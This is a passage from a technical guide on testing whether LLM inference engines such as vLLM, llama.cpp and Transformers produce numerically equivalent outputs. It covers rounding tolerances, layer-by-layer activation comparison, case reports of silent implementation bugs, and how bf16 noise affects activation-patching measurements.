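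Rounding can also affect the measurement. A true KL divergence is never negative, but more than a tenth of the values in llama.cpp's comparison are. The lowest is −0.00006, so differences of that size at a single position mean little. In another test, llama.cpp saved the fp16 model's logits as 16-bit integers and compared them with a fresh run. This conversion alone caused a mean KL divergence of 0.00055 nats, about as much as Ke and colleagues measured between vLLM and Transformers. It is therefore better to save reference logits in fp32.

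In the forum post *Difference in Log Probabilities Between vLLM and HF Model in Identical Environment*, a user got log-probabilities on the same GPU that differed by 0.001 to 0.002, such as −13.970478 from vLLM and −13.968750 from Transformers. The four Transformers values that the post gives in full are all exactly representable in fp16, while the vLLM values have finer resolution. Rounding the result to fp16 is enough to explain three of the four differences. The fourth is about 18 times as large as rounding can explain, so the stacks' values also differed before that rounding.

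llama.cpp also records the signed change in the probability of the correct next token, because absolute differences and KL divergence do not show whether the model got worse. With Llama 3 8B compressed to about 8 bits per weight, the 1st and 99th percentiles of this change were −3.7 and +3.5 percentage points, which looks like symmetric noise. With a roughly 2-bit version, they were −87 and +26 points, so the model had clearly become worse.

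### Comparing activations layer by layer

When the logits fail the equivalence test, comparing activations can locate the error. TransformerLens compares the residual stream with Transformers' hidden states after the embedding and after every layer. The first layer where they disagree contains the bug or its first visible effect. Inside that layer, the tester compares the queries, keys and values, then the attention output, then the feed-forward output. If the queries, keys and values match but the attention output does not, TransformerLens suggests checking how the code divides the heads.

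The relative distance that Khatri used, ‖x′ − x‖ / ‖x‖, works well here because activations vary in size between layers. Rounding error usually appears in the first layers and grows slowly, whereas a bug in one layer tends to cause a sudden jump. But a few very large entries can dominate the distance and hide errors in the rest of the vector. Checking the largest errors in individual entries, relative to each entry's usual size, makes it less likely that these errors are missed.

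Errors in one layer change the inputs to every later layer. To separate a component's own errors from those of earlier layers, a tester can give it the reference's input and compare its output with the reference's output. AWS Neuron's *Accuracy Debugging Design* includes separate tests of attention, feed-forward blocks, RMSNorm, embeddings, position encoding and whole layers. Such tests do not cover the scheduler or the KV cache of a running engine, so a full run is still needed.

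Interpretability research requires checking activations as well as logits, because an activation can be wrong even when the logits agree. TransformerLens offers several mathematically equivalent rearrangements of a model's weights, which change some activations but not the predictions. It recommends testing without them first. If the raw model passes and the rearranged one fails, turning on one rearrangement at a time shows which is responsible.

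### Published tolerances

| Source | Conditions | Metric | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens | fp32, eager attention | Largest logit difference | Typically below 0.00005; suspicious from 0.0001 |
| TransformerLens | fp32, PyTorch's fused attention | Largest logit difference | Below 0.0005 |
| TransformerLens | bf16, eager attention | Largest logit difference | Below 0.01 |
| Modular | Format not specified | Cosine distance | At most 0.001 |
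| Modular | Format not specified | Largest KL divergence | Typically at most 0.01 nats |
| AWS Neuron | bf16 against an fp32 reference | Relative error of the top 5, top 50, top 1,000 and all logits | 1.1%, 2%, 3% and 5% |
| NVIDIA | Same precision in both engines | Mean of exp(\|difference in log-probability\|) | 1.05 |

Of the engines here, only Modular's has a published limit on KL divergence. llama.cpp calculates KL divergence but sets no limit, and vLLM's tests do not use the metric.

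TransformerLens's bf16 limit is too strict for many models. If a logit near 20 rounds differently in the two stacks, the difference is one bf16 step of 0.125, which is 12 times the limit. Even for logits between 2 and 4, one step is 0.016, which still exceeds it. The limit can work only if all logits are small or the two stacks usually return the same bits. Such agreement is plausible for TransformerLens's current version, which keeps the original Hugging Face weights by default, but it is not realistic between Transformers and vLLM. In Modular's sample output, even the mean difference is 0.05 to 0.07.

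The fp32 limit also depends on scale. Near 20, a difference of 0.00005 is about 26 fp32 steps. Above 1,024, neighbouring fp32 numbers are 0.00012 apart, so a single step exceeds even TransformerLens's threshold for a suspicious difference. Many of Pythia-70M's logits are that large. An absolute limit should therefore be stated in terms of the number format and the size of the logits, for example "two bf16 steps at the size of the largest logit".

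AWS Neuron's relative limits scale with the size of the values being compared. A bf16 step is 0.4% to 0.8% of a number's value, so the 1.1% limit always allows an error of one step and sometimes two. For a logit of 20, it allows an error of 0.22. But relative error is a poor guide to the effect on predictions if the logits share a large offset.

If the differences in log-probability are normally distributed, NVIDIA's limit, a score of 1.05, corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.06 and a KL divergence of about 0.002 nats. Modular's limit of 0.01 nats corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.14, but it applies to the worst position rather than the average. The gap that Ke and colleagues found between vLLM and Transformers would give an NVIDIA score of about 1.03. Because NVIDIA's score is an average, it can miss rare errors. If one token in 100 has a probability wrong by a factor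 of five, the score rises by only 0.04.

Modular's KL limit is also too loose to catch some deliberate changes. In llama.cpp's tests, compressing Llama 3 8B's weights to 8 bits caused a mean KL divergence of 0.0014 nats, a seventh of the limit. An engine that loaded 8-bit weights by mistake could therefore pass a test with only 15 positions.

### Using the reference's own rounding error

A tester can avoid setting an arbitrary error limit by measuring how much error bf16 causes in the reference itself. This takes three runs on the same tokens: the eager reference in fp32, the eager reference in bf16, and the optimized stack in bf16. The tester then checks whether the optimized stack is further from the fp32 result than the bf16 reference is.

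Comparing the two bf16 runs directly gives less information than comparing each with fp32. If their errors are independent and equally large, the KL divergence between them is about twice the divergence of either from fp32, because the variances add. A direct comparison also cannot show which run is less accurate. For example, NVIDIA compared eager and compiled execution of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B in vLLM. Of 515 prompt log-probabilities, 96 fell outside a tolerance of 0.001, and the largest difference was 0.39. Turning off PyTorch's compiler, Inductor, but keeping the CUDA graphs brought all of them within the tolerance, so the compiled code caused the difference. NVIDIA treats eager execution as the ground truth, but fused code often rounds less. Only a more precise third run could show which version was closer to the exact result.

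AWS Neuron has built this three-way comparison into its tests. Hugging Face's implementation runs on a CPU in fp32 and bf16, and both results are compared with those from the chip. A model passes if it meets any one of three conditions:

- All prompts stay within the fixed relative limits.
- The standard deviation of the chip's errors is no larger than that of the bf16 reference's errors.
- The Bhattacharyya coefficient of the two error distributions is at least 0.99.

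The Bhattacharyya coefficient measures how much two distributions overlap. For densities f and g, it is ∫ √(f(x) g(x)) dx, which is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for those with no overlap. The condition on standard deviations is strict, because a stack exactly as accurate as the reference would fail it about half the time by chance. The overlap condition is looser, allowing the chip's standard deviation to be up to 22% larger if both sets of errors are normal with mean zero.

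The overlap condition can miss large errors when they are rare. Suppose a fraction ε of the chip's errors are far outside the normal range and the rest are distributed like the reference's errors. The coefficient is then √(1 − ε), which stays above 0.99 until ε reaches almost 2%. A bug that badly damages one logit in 100 could therefore pass, even if it had exceeded the fixed limits. AWS Neuron also reports the ratio of the chip's error to the reference's for each token, with 1.5 as the usual limit. These ratios do not affect the verdict, but they are worth checking. AWS Neuron's example of a real prefill bug has a ratio of 7.25 at the first token.

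The ratio of errors at a single token can be misleadingly large, because the bf16 reference may happen to be almost exact there. Comparing the same percentile of both error distributions avoids dividing by a number close to zero. Tokens from one prompt are not independent, so a tester who wants an uncertainty range should resample whole prompts. A reasonable rule might require the optimized stack's median and 99.9th percentile errors to be at most 1.5 times the reference's. The exact factor is a judgement, but it does not depend on the size of the logits.

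The three-way test is insensitive to small bugs. If a bug adds an independent error half as large as the rounding error, the total error rises by only 12%, since √(1 + 0.5²) is 1.12, and this would pass the overlap condition. AWS Neuron's test of individual components is looser, allowing three times the reference's error. A researcher looking for small effects may care about such a bug, because its error can point in the same direction on every prompt, and then averaging over prompts won't remove it.

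The bf16 reference can also be too inaccurate to test against. In Pythia-70M, bf16 arithmetic raised the loss by more than 2 nats, so a stack with an equally large error would pass. In mixture-of-experts models, the fp32 and bf16 runs may use different experts, which widens the range of errors that the test accepts. The test should therefore check the absolute distance from fp32 as well as the ratio.

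### The fp64 check

A small difference in fp32 can come from rounding or from a bug, and its size alone does not show which. TransformerLens recommends running both stacks in fp64 to find out. If the difference drops by about eight orders of magnitude, it came from rounding, and if it stays about the same, it came from a bug.

Repeating the comparison in fp64 helps distinguish rounding differences from bugs because the unit roundoff of fp64 is 2^29 (about 500 million) times smaller than that of fp32. A rounding difference of 0.00005 in fp32 should shrink to about 10^-13, while a wrong constant in a normalization layer has the same effect in both formats. The fp64 comparison can also find a bug that passes the fp32 test. If the difference falls only from 0.00004 to 0.000001, fp32 rounding had hidden a smaller error.

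The difference that remains in the fp64 run may come from fp32 rounding rather than a bug. Some model code converts numbers to fp32 for normalization or softmax, whatever format the user has chosen. If the two stacks carry out such a step differently, their results still differ by about the size of fp32 rounding error. The tester has to remove these conversions or check whether they explain the remaining difference.

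The larger problem is that many optimized stacks cannot run in fp64. Standard FlashAttention kernels, for instance, accept only formats of 16 bits or fewer. The check therefore suits a comparison between two plain implementations, such as TransformerLens and Transformers, better than a comparison with a serving engine. If the engine supports fp32, a similar check switches both stacks from bf16 to fp32, with TF32 turned off. Rounding differences should then shrink by a factor of up to 65,536. But the engine will probably use different kernels in fp32, so the error from a bug in a bf16 kernel would also disappear and look like rounding.

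Memory is a smaller obstacle. The weights of an 8-billion-parameter model take 64 GB in fp64, which fits in the main memory of many servers. Running a short prompt on a CPU is enough for the comparison.

A difference can be harmful even when the check attributes it to rounding, as in Pythia-70M. The check also cannot detect an error that both stacks share, such as a wrong constant copied from one to the other, because the stacks then agree in every format.

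### Tools for interpretability research

Interpretability tools differ in how much of the original model code they keep, so they need different tests. nnterp, a library that gives many models the same interface, runs Hugging Face's own implementation. Dumas (2025), in *nnterp*, contrasts this with rewriting each model, which can introduce numerical differences. When nnterp loads a model, it checks that:

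- the components return arrays of the expected shape
- attention weights add up to one
- changing an activation changes the output
- skipping layers preserves causality.

These tests can catch errors that a comparison of unedited logits would miss, such as an edit that has no effect because the library attached it to the wrong component. They do not measure numerical distance from a reference, so a model with a wrong normalization constant could pass all of them. Dumas describes them as sanity checks, not guarantees of correctness.

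vLLM-Lens, a plugin that reads and edits the residual stream inside vLLM, has the opposite strengths. It runs at close to the speed of ordinary vLLM and supports very large models, but it uses vLLM's kernels and changing batches. Its developers' benchmarks measure speed, so users have to measure numerical agreement themselves. One suitable test captures the residual stream for fixed token IDs and compares it with Transformers' hidden states at the layers of interest. The plugin also has to work out which rows of a mixed batch belong to which request. Running prompts of different lengths together and then separately would reveal a mistake in this bookkeeping, because activations from the wrong prompt differ by far more than rounding error.

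### Thresholds learned from trusted configurations

A tester can also set a threshold from the variation between configurations they already trust. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach to check whether a company that sells access to a model runs the advertised version. The same method can test a researcher's own inference stack.

Their main method, Token-DiFR, needs only the generated tokens and the random seed. It relies on the Gumbel-noise sampling described earlier. A trusted implementation recomputes the logits z and adds the same noise g, scaled by the temperature T. The score of a claimed token c is

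s = max_k(z_k + T · g_k) − (z_c + T · g_c).

The score is zero if the trusted implementation picks the same token. A score of 0.05 suggests a near-tie that rounding decided, while a score of 3 is hard to explain by rounding. Very large scores are capped so that a few cannot dominate the average. With greedy decoding, the noise disappears and no shared seed is needed.

More than 98% of tokens usually match, so the test has to average many scores. The tester collects scores from trusted configurations, such as different GPUs, and sets the threshold so that few of them would cause a false alarm. Karvonen and colleagues measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a batch of tokens from a faulty configuration scores higher than one from a trusted configuration. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the results were:

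| Tokens per batch | Weights in 4 bits | KV cache in fp8 | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.978 | 0.832 | 0.528 |
| 300 | 0.999 | 0.922 | 0.556 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 0.979 | 0.624 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.769 |

Activations give a stronger signal than tokens because they differ even when the tokens match. A second method, Activation-DiFR, compresses the activation vectors from the optimized stack and the reference with a random projection, then measures the distance between them. It detected 4-bit weights in the same model with an AUC above 0.999 from two tokens.

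Averaging is again a poor way to find rare errors. Karvonen and colleagues simulated a bug that chose at random between the two most likely tokens 1% of the time. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the average score could not separate the bug from normal variation. When they set all but about the largest 0.01% of scores to zero before averaging, the test detected the bug perfectly with 10,000 tokens. They recommend tracking several such summaries, since each suits a different type of error.

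The choice of trusted configurations largely determines what the test can find. Karvonen and colleagues had planned to include Hugging Face's implementation among them. For the two dense models in the study, it agreed with vLLM about as well as vLLM agreed with itself on other GPUs. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, it did not:

| Configuration, compared with vLLM in bf16 | Mean score | 99th percentile |
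|---|---|---|
| vLLM on four H200 GPUs | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| vLLM on one A100 | 0.02 | 0.61 |
| vLLM with the KV cache in fp8 | 0.02 | 0.52 |
| vLLM with weights in 4 bits | 0.05 | 1.35 |
| Hugging Face | 0.06 | 2.26 |

Karvonen and colleagues compare the Hugging Face gap to the gap from an fp8 cache, but by these two measures it was larger than the gap from 4-bit weights. They left Hugging Face out of the trusted group for their main results. Including it would have made the range of accepted scores wide enough to admit a seriously compressed model. Differences in expert routing are a likely cause of the gap, given what Yu and colleagues found in another mixture-of-experts model, but the study does not establish this. An undetected bug in one of the implementations could produce the same gap.

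A high score shows that a stack is unusual, but not why. Karvonen and colleagues tested five companies that offered Llama 3.1 8B in November 2025. Groq's scores were close to those of the bf16 reference, while those of Cerebras, DeepInfra and Hyperbolic were higher than expected for the advertised model. At least part of the difference for Cerebras and DeepInfra was probably not numerical, because both used an older conversation template with a different system prompt, so their models received different text.

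## Case reports of silent implementation errors

A silent error is a fault in an inference stack that raises no exception and leaves the output fluent. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a typical case in *EKKA*. When vLLM served Google's Gemma 3, accuracy on HellaSwag, a benchmark of everyday reasoning, dropped by nearly 30%. In one arithmetic problem, the model correctly listed purchases of $15, $3 and $2 but then added 15 + 15 + 15. The cause was a setting that limited attention to nearby tokens in every layer, when every sixth layer should have attended to the whole text. Developers took three months to find it, according to Gu and colleagues' blog post *Ekka* (2026).

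### Reported errors in vLLM and SGLang

Gu and colleagues, at the University of Washington and Amazon Web Services, searched the bug reports of vLLM and SGLang for words such as "accuracy", "inconsistent" and "garbage". They read the candidates and kept 90, including some in which the output was obvious gibberish. For the 70 reports that developers had already closed, they classified the causes:

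| Cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Engine code, such as asynchronous execution or CUDA graphs | 30.6% |
| Model code, including wrong settings and conversation templates | 25.5% |
| Kernels | 24.5% |
| Numerical precision alone | 19.4% |

These shares are consistent with a total of 98 rather than 70, so some reports probably fall under more than one cause. The most common symptom, at 43.8%, was plausible text with lower benchmark scores.

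The last row of the table lists cases where rounding looked like a bug. Users reported wrong or inconsistent results, but developers found no mistake in the program's logic. In one case, the embedding model e5-mistral-7b-instruct gave different results in vLLM and Transformers because vLLM computed a running total in bf16, which can lose small terms.

### How Ekka locates a fault

In about half of the closed cases, developers had compared the engine with another framework by hand. Ekka automates this comparison by running the same prompt through the suspect engine and a trusted reference, usually Transformers, and recording the output of every component. A language-model agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the main tests, then works out how the two programs correspond.

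Matching components between vLLM and Transformers by name is unreliable. vLLM has one component for queries, keys and values, where Transformers has three. Both have a component called RotaryEmbedding, but it calculates sines and cosines in Transformers and applies the rotation in vLLM. Ekka therefore gives the agent a compressed outline of each model and a tool for looking up the code. The agent must match every component or explain why it has no counterpart, and a checking program rejects invalid matches.

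Next, the agent writes short Python functions that convert the recorded outputs to the same shape. For example, one function joins each token's query (1,024 entries), key (512) and value (512) into one vector of 2,048 entries, as in vLLM. This step is easy to get wrong. On a subset of nine bugs, Ekka succeeded in 84% of runs, but in only 39% without its helper tools and library of correct conversions.

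To separate bugs from rounding, Ekka calculates an error ratio for each component:

R = ‖X_T − Y_R‖ / (‖X_R − Y_R‖ + ε).

Here X_T and X_R are the low-precision outputs of the suspect engine and the reference, Y_R is the reference's fp32 output, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. AWS Neuron's three-way test applies the same principle to logits. In three correctly working models, the median ratio was between 0.86 and 1.09, and the 99th percentile never exceeded 1.41. Faulty components had much higher ratios, as these examples show:

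| Error | Faulty component | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 in SGLang: wrong attention window size | Attention | 3.13 |
| ERNIE 4.5 in vLLM: wrong number format | Gate | 9.47 |
| Gemma 3 in vLLM: attention window in every layer | Attention | 17.00 |
| Llama 4 in vLLM: normalization over the wrong dimension | Query normalization | 17.49 |
| Qwen3 Reranker in vLLM: layer split wrongly across GPUs | Final score | 1,093.75 |

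The ratio is a poor measure of severity. The error with a ratio of 3.13 produced garbage, while the one with a ratio of 17.00 left the text fluent.

An error in one component also affects later ones, so Ekka looks for the earliest point after which ratios stay above about 1.5. An isolated spike is more likely to come from faulty conversion code.

Gu and colleagues tested Ekka on 17 errors with known causes. A single run identified the faulty component 80% of the time, 28 and 34 percentage points more often than two general coding agents using the same language model. With five runs per error, Ekka found 15 of the 17 faults (88%). Ekka could list three suspected components per run, so its first choice may have been right less often than these figures. A diagnosis cost about $30.

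Ekka also diagnosed four errors in reports that were still open, and developers confirmed all four. One of the four is also among the 17. The tests covered only reproducible errors in model code and kernels. Ekka is less suitable for scheduling and concurrency errors, which may not cause the same difference each time.

Like AWS Neuron's test, Ekka can miss small bugs. An independent error as large as the reference's rounding error raises the ratio only to about 1.4, which is below the threshold. The smallest ratio in the nine-bug subset, 3.13, corresponds to a bug that causes an error about three times as large as the rounding error. The wide gap between correct and faulty components may exist partly because people rarely notice and report smaller bugs.

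### Recurring errors in ported models

TransformerLens lists common errors in its model adapters in order of frequency, without giving counts. Wrong settings for rotary position embedding come first.

In rotary position embedding, each rotation angle is the token's position times a frequency. Some models lower certain frequencies to handle longer texts. If the correct frequency is 0.0000125 radians per token, but a port omits the scaling and uses 0.0001, the angle between tokens 10 positions apart is wrong by 0.0009 radians, which is small compared with bf16 rounding. At 10,000 positions apart, the error is 0.9 radians, about 50 degrees.

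Grouping attention heads incorrectly causes a large error even in short texts. An attention head is one of several attention calculations that run in parallel in a layer, and many models let a group of query heads share one set of keys and values. With 32 query heads and 8 key-value heads, the first four query heads should use the first key-value head, the next four the second, and so on. If the code assigns the key-value heads in rotation, only 4 of the 32 query heads get the right one.

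Gemma models multiply each token's initial vector by the square root of its dimension. Omitting this step makes a 3,072-dimensional vector about 55 times too small. The first normalization largely corrects the scale of the first block's input. But the block's output is then added to the original vector in the residual stream, where it is about 55 times too large relative to that vector.

A soft cap replaces a score z with c · tanh(z/c). With c = 30, logits of 20 and 18 become 17.5 and 16.1. A port that omits the cap leaves the gap at 2 instead of 1.4, so the top token becomes 7.4 times as likely as the second instead of 3.9 times. Gemma 2 also caps its attention scores, and omitting that cap changes the activations. Unsloth's *2x faster Gemma 2 finetuning + 63% less VRAM* (2024), a post by a developer of fine-tuning software, reports that omitting the attention cap affected the 9-billion-weight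 model's loss only somewhat, while the 27-billion-weight model was far more sensitive. A test on the smaller model could therefore understate the error's effect on the larger one.

RMSNorm adds a small constant, epsilon, to the mean square before taking the square root, to avoid dividing by zero. Model implementations store epsilon under different names, so code may read it from the wrong place. If the code uses 10^-6 instead of the correct 10^-5, the output is 0.00045% too large for a vector with a mean square of 1. For a mean square of 0.001, it is 0.45% too large, about the size of a bf16 rounding error.

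### Finding the first difference

Suppose a port uses the wrong rotary scaling and its logits fail a comparison with the reference in fp32. Following TransformerLens's procedure, a tester compares the embeddings, which match, and then the residual stream after the first layer, which differs. Inside that layer, the normalized input and the queries, keys and values before rotation all match. The attention output is the first result that differs, so the fault lies in the rotation or the attention computation that follows it.

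Several errors could produce this pattern, but changing the length of the text helps distinguish them:

| Possible error | With one token | With longer texts |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong head grouping | Output differs | Output differs |
| Missing attention soft cap | Output matches | Can differ from two tokens onward |
| Wrong rotary scaling | Output matches | Angle error grows with distance |
| Attention window wrongly applied | Output matches | Output matches until the text exceeds the window |

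With one token, attention output depends only on the values, so wrong grouping is the only one of these errors that still affects it. If the output matches for one token but differs slightly for ten and much more for several thousand, rotary scaling is the most likely cause. The tester can then compare the rotated queries and keys directly, but has to add code to record them because Transformers does not return them by default.

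An implementation error may first change the output in a later layer. In the Gemma 3 case, the first five layers should use an attention window, so their outputs match the reference even in the faulty engine. The sixth layer should attend to the whole text, and the outputs first differ there when the text is longer than the window.

### Errors smaller than a rounding step

Unsloth's *Fixing All Gemma Bugs* (2024) documents several very small mistakes in implementations of Google's first Gemma models. Some used the exact formula for GELU, a smooth function in the feed-forward blocks, which is wrong for Gemma because the model uses an approximation based on tanh. For an input of 2.7, the exact formula gives 2.6906 and the approximation gives 2.6911. Neighbouring bf16 numbers near 2.7 are 0.016 apart, about 33 times the difference between the two results.

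The embedding scale, which is the square root of 3,072, raises a similar problem. Its value is 55.4256, but Google's code rounds it to 55.5 when it runs in bf16. An implementation that does not round the scale makes every initial vector 0.13% smaller than Google's. This difference is a third of the largest possible bf16 rounding error, but it has the same sign for every token.

Rounding can also cause an implementation error. The Keras version of Gemma stored token positions in bf16, which rounded positions 8,190 and 8,191 to 8,192. Because bf16 represents whole numbers up to 256 exactly, a test on a short prompt would not have revealed the mistake. Unsloth found the same problem in Hugging Face's code for Llama and Gemma, which many testers would have used as their reference. Such an error in the bf16 reference would also make a test like Ekka's less sensitive.

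Comparing more than two implementations helps expose errors. According to a comment in the forum thread *Dont download, google scuttled this model*, the Gemma errors were found by comparing five. But popular implementations can share a mistake. Unsloth reports that Llama 4's epsilon had to be corrected from 10^-6 to 10^-5 in both llama.cpp and Transformers, so comparing only those two might have missed the error.

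Other errors depend on the shape of the data. A change to llama.cpp, *metal : fix NORM/RMS_NORM for row lengths that leave a partial simdgroup*, corrected a kernel for Apple GPUs. In this kernel, groups of 32 threads each computed part of a sum, and in the final step each thread of a group read one partial sum. With 130 threads, the last group had only two threads, so it read only two of the five partial sums. Row lengths that filled the last group gave correct results.

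### Anthropic's degraded responses

Anthropic runs Claude on NVIDIA GPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and Google's TPUs. Its *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults that made some answers worse in August and September 2025. One sent some requests to servers configured for longer texts, affecting 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. Another occasionally gave unsuitable tokens a high probability on TPUs, so a few English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters.

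The third fault came from mixed precision. Claude's code calculated token probabilities in bf16, but the TPU compiler could run some operations in fp32 for speed. Operations could therefore give different results for which token was most likely, and that token was sometimes missing from the selection.

As a simplified example, suppose the two most likely tokens have probabilities of 0.4010 and 0.4005, which both round to 0.4004 in bf16. If one operation finds the maximum probability in fp32 and another keeps only tokens whose bf16 probability is at least that maximum, the second discards both tokens.

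Anthropic noticed the missing tokens in December 2024 and added a workaround for temperature zero. It later found that the apparent bug was the expected behaviour of a compiler setting. In late August 2025, it rewrote the sampling code to fix the precision mismatch and removed the workaround.

Removing the workaround exposed a compiler bug in approximate top-k, an operation that quickly finds the most likely tokens. The operation should make mistakes only among the least likely of these tokens, but for certain batch sizes and model configurations it returned completely wrong results.

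The failure also depended on which operations ran before or after top-k and on whether debugging tools were on. Code that records intermediate values could therefore make such a bug disappear. Comparing logits could also miss it, because top-k runs after the model computes them. A more direct test would give the fast operation and an exact CPU version the same probabilities at every batch size in use, then compare the selected tokens. Anthropic switched to exact top-k, which was no longer much slower, and standardized some other operations on fp32.

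Anthropic had not found the problems through its benchmarks, safety evaluations or trial releases to small groups of users. It says that one reason was Claude's ability to recover from isolated mistakes, and that the company also relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Faults that affect few requests are especially hard to detect with benchmarks. If a model normally scores 80% and a fault makes its answers to 0.8% of requests wrong, the score falls by only 0.64 points, which is less than the standard error of about 1.3 points on a benchmark of 1,000 questions.

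User reports were also confusing, because the three faults had different symptoms and affected the platforms at different rates. Privacy controls limited engineers' access to the conversations they needed to reproduce the problems. Anthropic has since developed evaluations that better distinguish working implementations from broken ones, and it plans to run quality checks continuously on its production systems.

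### How common silent errors are

Case reports show that these errors happen and what traces they leave, but not how often they happen. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) classifies 929 bugs from five engines, sampled from reports that developers had closed by December 2024. Crashes made up 65%, unexpected output 13% and "silent errors" 1%. The paper defines silent errors narrowly, as internal faults that the engine does not detect, such as converting a broken model file without a warning. Many of the errors that Gu and colleagues collected would instead count as unexpected output.

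Both collections also include a silent error only if someone had reason to doubt the output, so popular models and large errors are likely to be overrepresented. A systematic search can find errors that were not yet known. *TTrace* (2025), which compares distributed training with a single-device reference, found 14 silent bugs in the training framework Megatron-LM, three of them new. Estimating how common such errors are would require testing a random sample of models and engine versions, including those with no reported problems.

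## Small effects in activation patching

An inference stack can pass a reference-equivalence test and still be too noisy for activation patching. A patching result is a difference between two runs of the same model, and a logit error of a few hundredths can be larger than that.

In the earlier example, the researcher copied an activation from the prompt about France (the clean run) into the run on the prompt about Italy (the corrupted run). If m is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome", a common measure of the patch is

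effect = (m_patched − m_corrupted) / (m_clean − m_corrupted).

An effect of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and an effect of 1 means it fully restored the clean result. Researchers call copying from the clean run into the corrupted one denoising, and the reverse noising. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) warn in *How to Use and Interpret Activation Patching* that the two directions are not symmetric and that different corrupted prompts give different information. Zhang and Nanda (2024) found little consensus on how to set up these experiments in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. An effect of 2% in one study may therefore mean something different from 2% in another.

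### Published gaps and thresholds

Researchers usually patch many components and rank them by effect. A model with 32 layers of 32 attention heads has 1,024 heads, so if their effects added up to 100%, the average effect would be about 0.1%.

The total gap between the clean and corrupted results also varies widely. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) studied two reward models, which score a chatbot's answers with a single number, and ran both in bf16. The average gap between a preferred and a rejected answer was 4.5 to 9.4 for Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, depending on the type of question, but only 0.02 to 0.10 for ArmoRM-Llama3-8B. If ArmoRM's scores lie between 0.125 and 0.25, neighbouring bf16 numbers are 0.001 apart, which is 5% of a gap of 0.02. If Skywork's scores lie between 8 and 16, the spacing is 1.4% of a gap of 4.5.

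Nadaf also compared patching effects with a linear estimate of each component's contribution. The mean rank correlation was −0.26 for Skywork and −0.03 for ArmoRM. Nadaf suggests that redundant pathways in the models compensate for a patch. Rounding may also contribute to the ArmoRM result, because noise pulls a correlation towards zero, but it would not explain the negative correlation for Skywork. Repeating some of the patches in fp32 would show how much of the disagreement is numerical.

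Other studies use a threshold instead of a ranking. ACDC, a widely used algorithm for finding circuits, treats the model as a graph whose edges carry one component's output to another. It patches one edge at a time and removes the edge if the output changes by less than a threshold. A common measure of this change is the KL divergence from the full model's output. *PAHQ* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 thresholds between 0.001 and 3.16, the same range as the original ACDC study.

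### A 1% effect in bf16

Suppose the clean and corrupted logit differences are 3.0 apart, and the model returns logits near 20 in bf16, where adjacent values are 0.125 apart. A component with a true effect of 1% shifts the logit difference by 0.03, about a quarter of a step. On a single prompt, the researcher may therefore see either no effect or a shift of one step, which looks like an effect of about 4%.

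Averaging over prompts can recover the true value. Rounding to a multiple of 0.125 causes an error with a standard deviation of 0.125/√12, or 0.036. The measured shift depends on four rounded logits, two from the patched run and two from the unpatched one. If their errors are independent, the shift has a standard deviation of 2 × 0.036, or 0.072. Averaging over n prompts divides this by √n, so the true shift equals two standard errors when

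n = (2 × 0.0722 / 0.03)² ≈ 23.1,

which means 24 prompts. Even then, about half of all such experiments would measure a shift below two standard errors. With twice as many prompts, about one in five would.

The number of prompts grows with the inverse square of the effect:

| True effect | Shift in the logit difference | Prompts needed in bf16 | Prompts needed in fp16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3 | 1 | 1 |
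| 3% | 0.09 | 3 | 1 |
| 1% | 0.03 | 24 | 1 |
| 0.3% | 0.009 | 258 | 5 |
| 0.1% | 0.003 | 2,315 | 37 |

In fp32, a shift of 0.03 is about 16,000 steps, so this source of error is negligible.

The independence assumption can overstate how many prompts are needed. Suppose the patch raises one logit by 0.015 and lowers the other by 0.015, and the final rounding is the only error. Each logit then has a 12% chance of crossing a rounding boundary. The measured shift is 0 on 77% of prompts, 0.125 on 21% and 0.25 on the rest. Its average is still 0.03, but its standard deviation is only 0.057, so 15 prompts are enough. However, a bf16 model also rounds in every layer between the patch and the output, which adds errors that neither calculation includes.

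A researcher can avoid the final rounding by computing the logit difference in fp32 as (w_a − w_b) · h, where h is the final normalized activation vector and w_a and w_b are the two tokens' output weights. This takes one dot product per prompt. Converting bf16 logits to fp32 before subtracting them does not help, because the model has already rounded them.

Averaging cannot remove an error that has the same sign on every prompt. If a mismatch between two stacks adds 0.02 to every measured shift, a component with a true effect of 1% appears to have an effect of 1.7%. With 24 prompts, the standard error is 0.015, so the result is still compatible with the true value, but with 2,400 prompts it falls to 0.0015 and the researcher would confidently report the wrong value. Such errors are plausible. For example, the unrounded embedding scale in some Gemma implementations made every initial vector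 slightly too small.

### Rankings, absolute values and thresholds

The estimate of 24 prompts applies to one component that the researcher chose in advance. In a scan of 1,024 heads, some will appear important by chance.

If the researcher compares every patched run with the same unpatched run, errors in the unpatched run shift all the effects equally and don't change the ranking. Errors in the patched runs differ from head to head. With two rounded logits per run, these errors have a standard deviation of 0.051 on one prompt and about 0.010 after averaging over 24 prompts. The largest of 1,024 normally distributed errors is typically 3.2 standard deviations, or 0.034. A head with no effect could therefore rank first with an apparent effect of 1.1%.

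Taking absolute values too early makes averaging much less useful. Wang and colleagues write ACDC's measure for an edge e as

ΔL(e) = E |L(without e) − L(with e)|,

where L is the loss and E is the average over pairs of clean and corrupted prompts. The absolute value comes before the average, so positive and negative errors no longer cancel. In the logit example, with normally distributed errors, a component with no effect would have an average absolute shift of 0.058. A component with a true shift of 0.03 would have one of 0.063. More prompts would make both numbers more precise without moving them closer to the true values. Averaging the signed shifts first and then taking the absolute value avoids this problem if the true effect has the same sign on most prompts.

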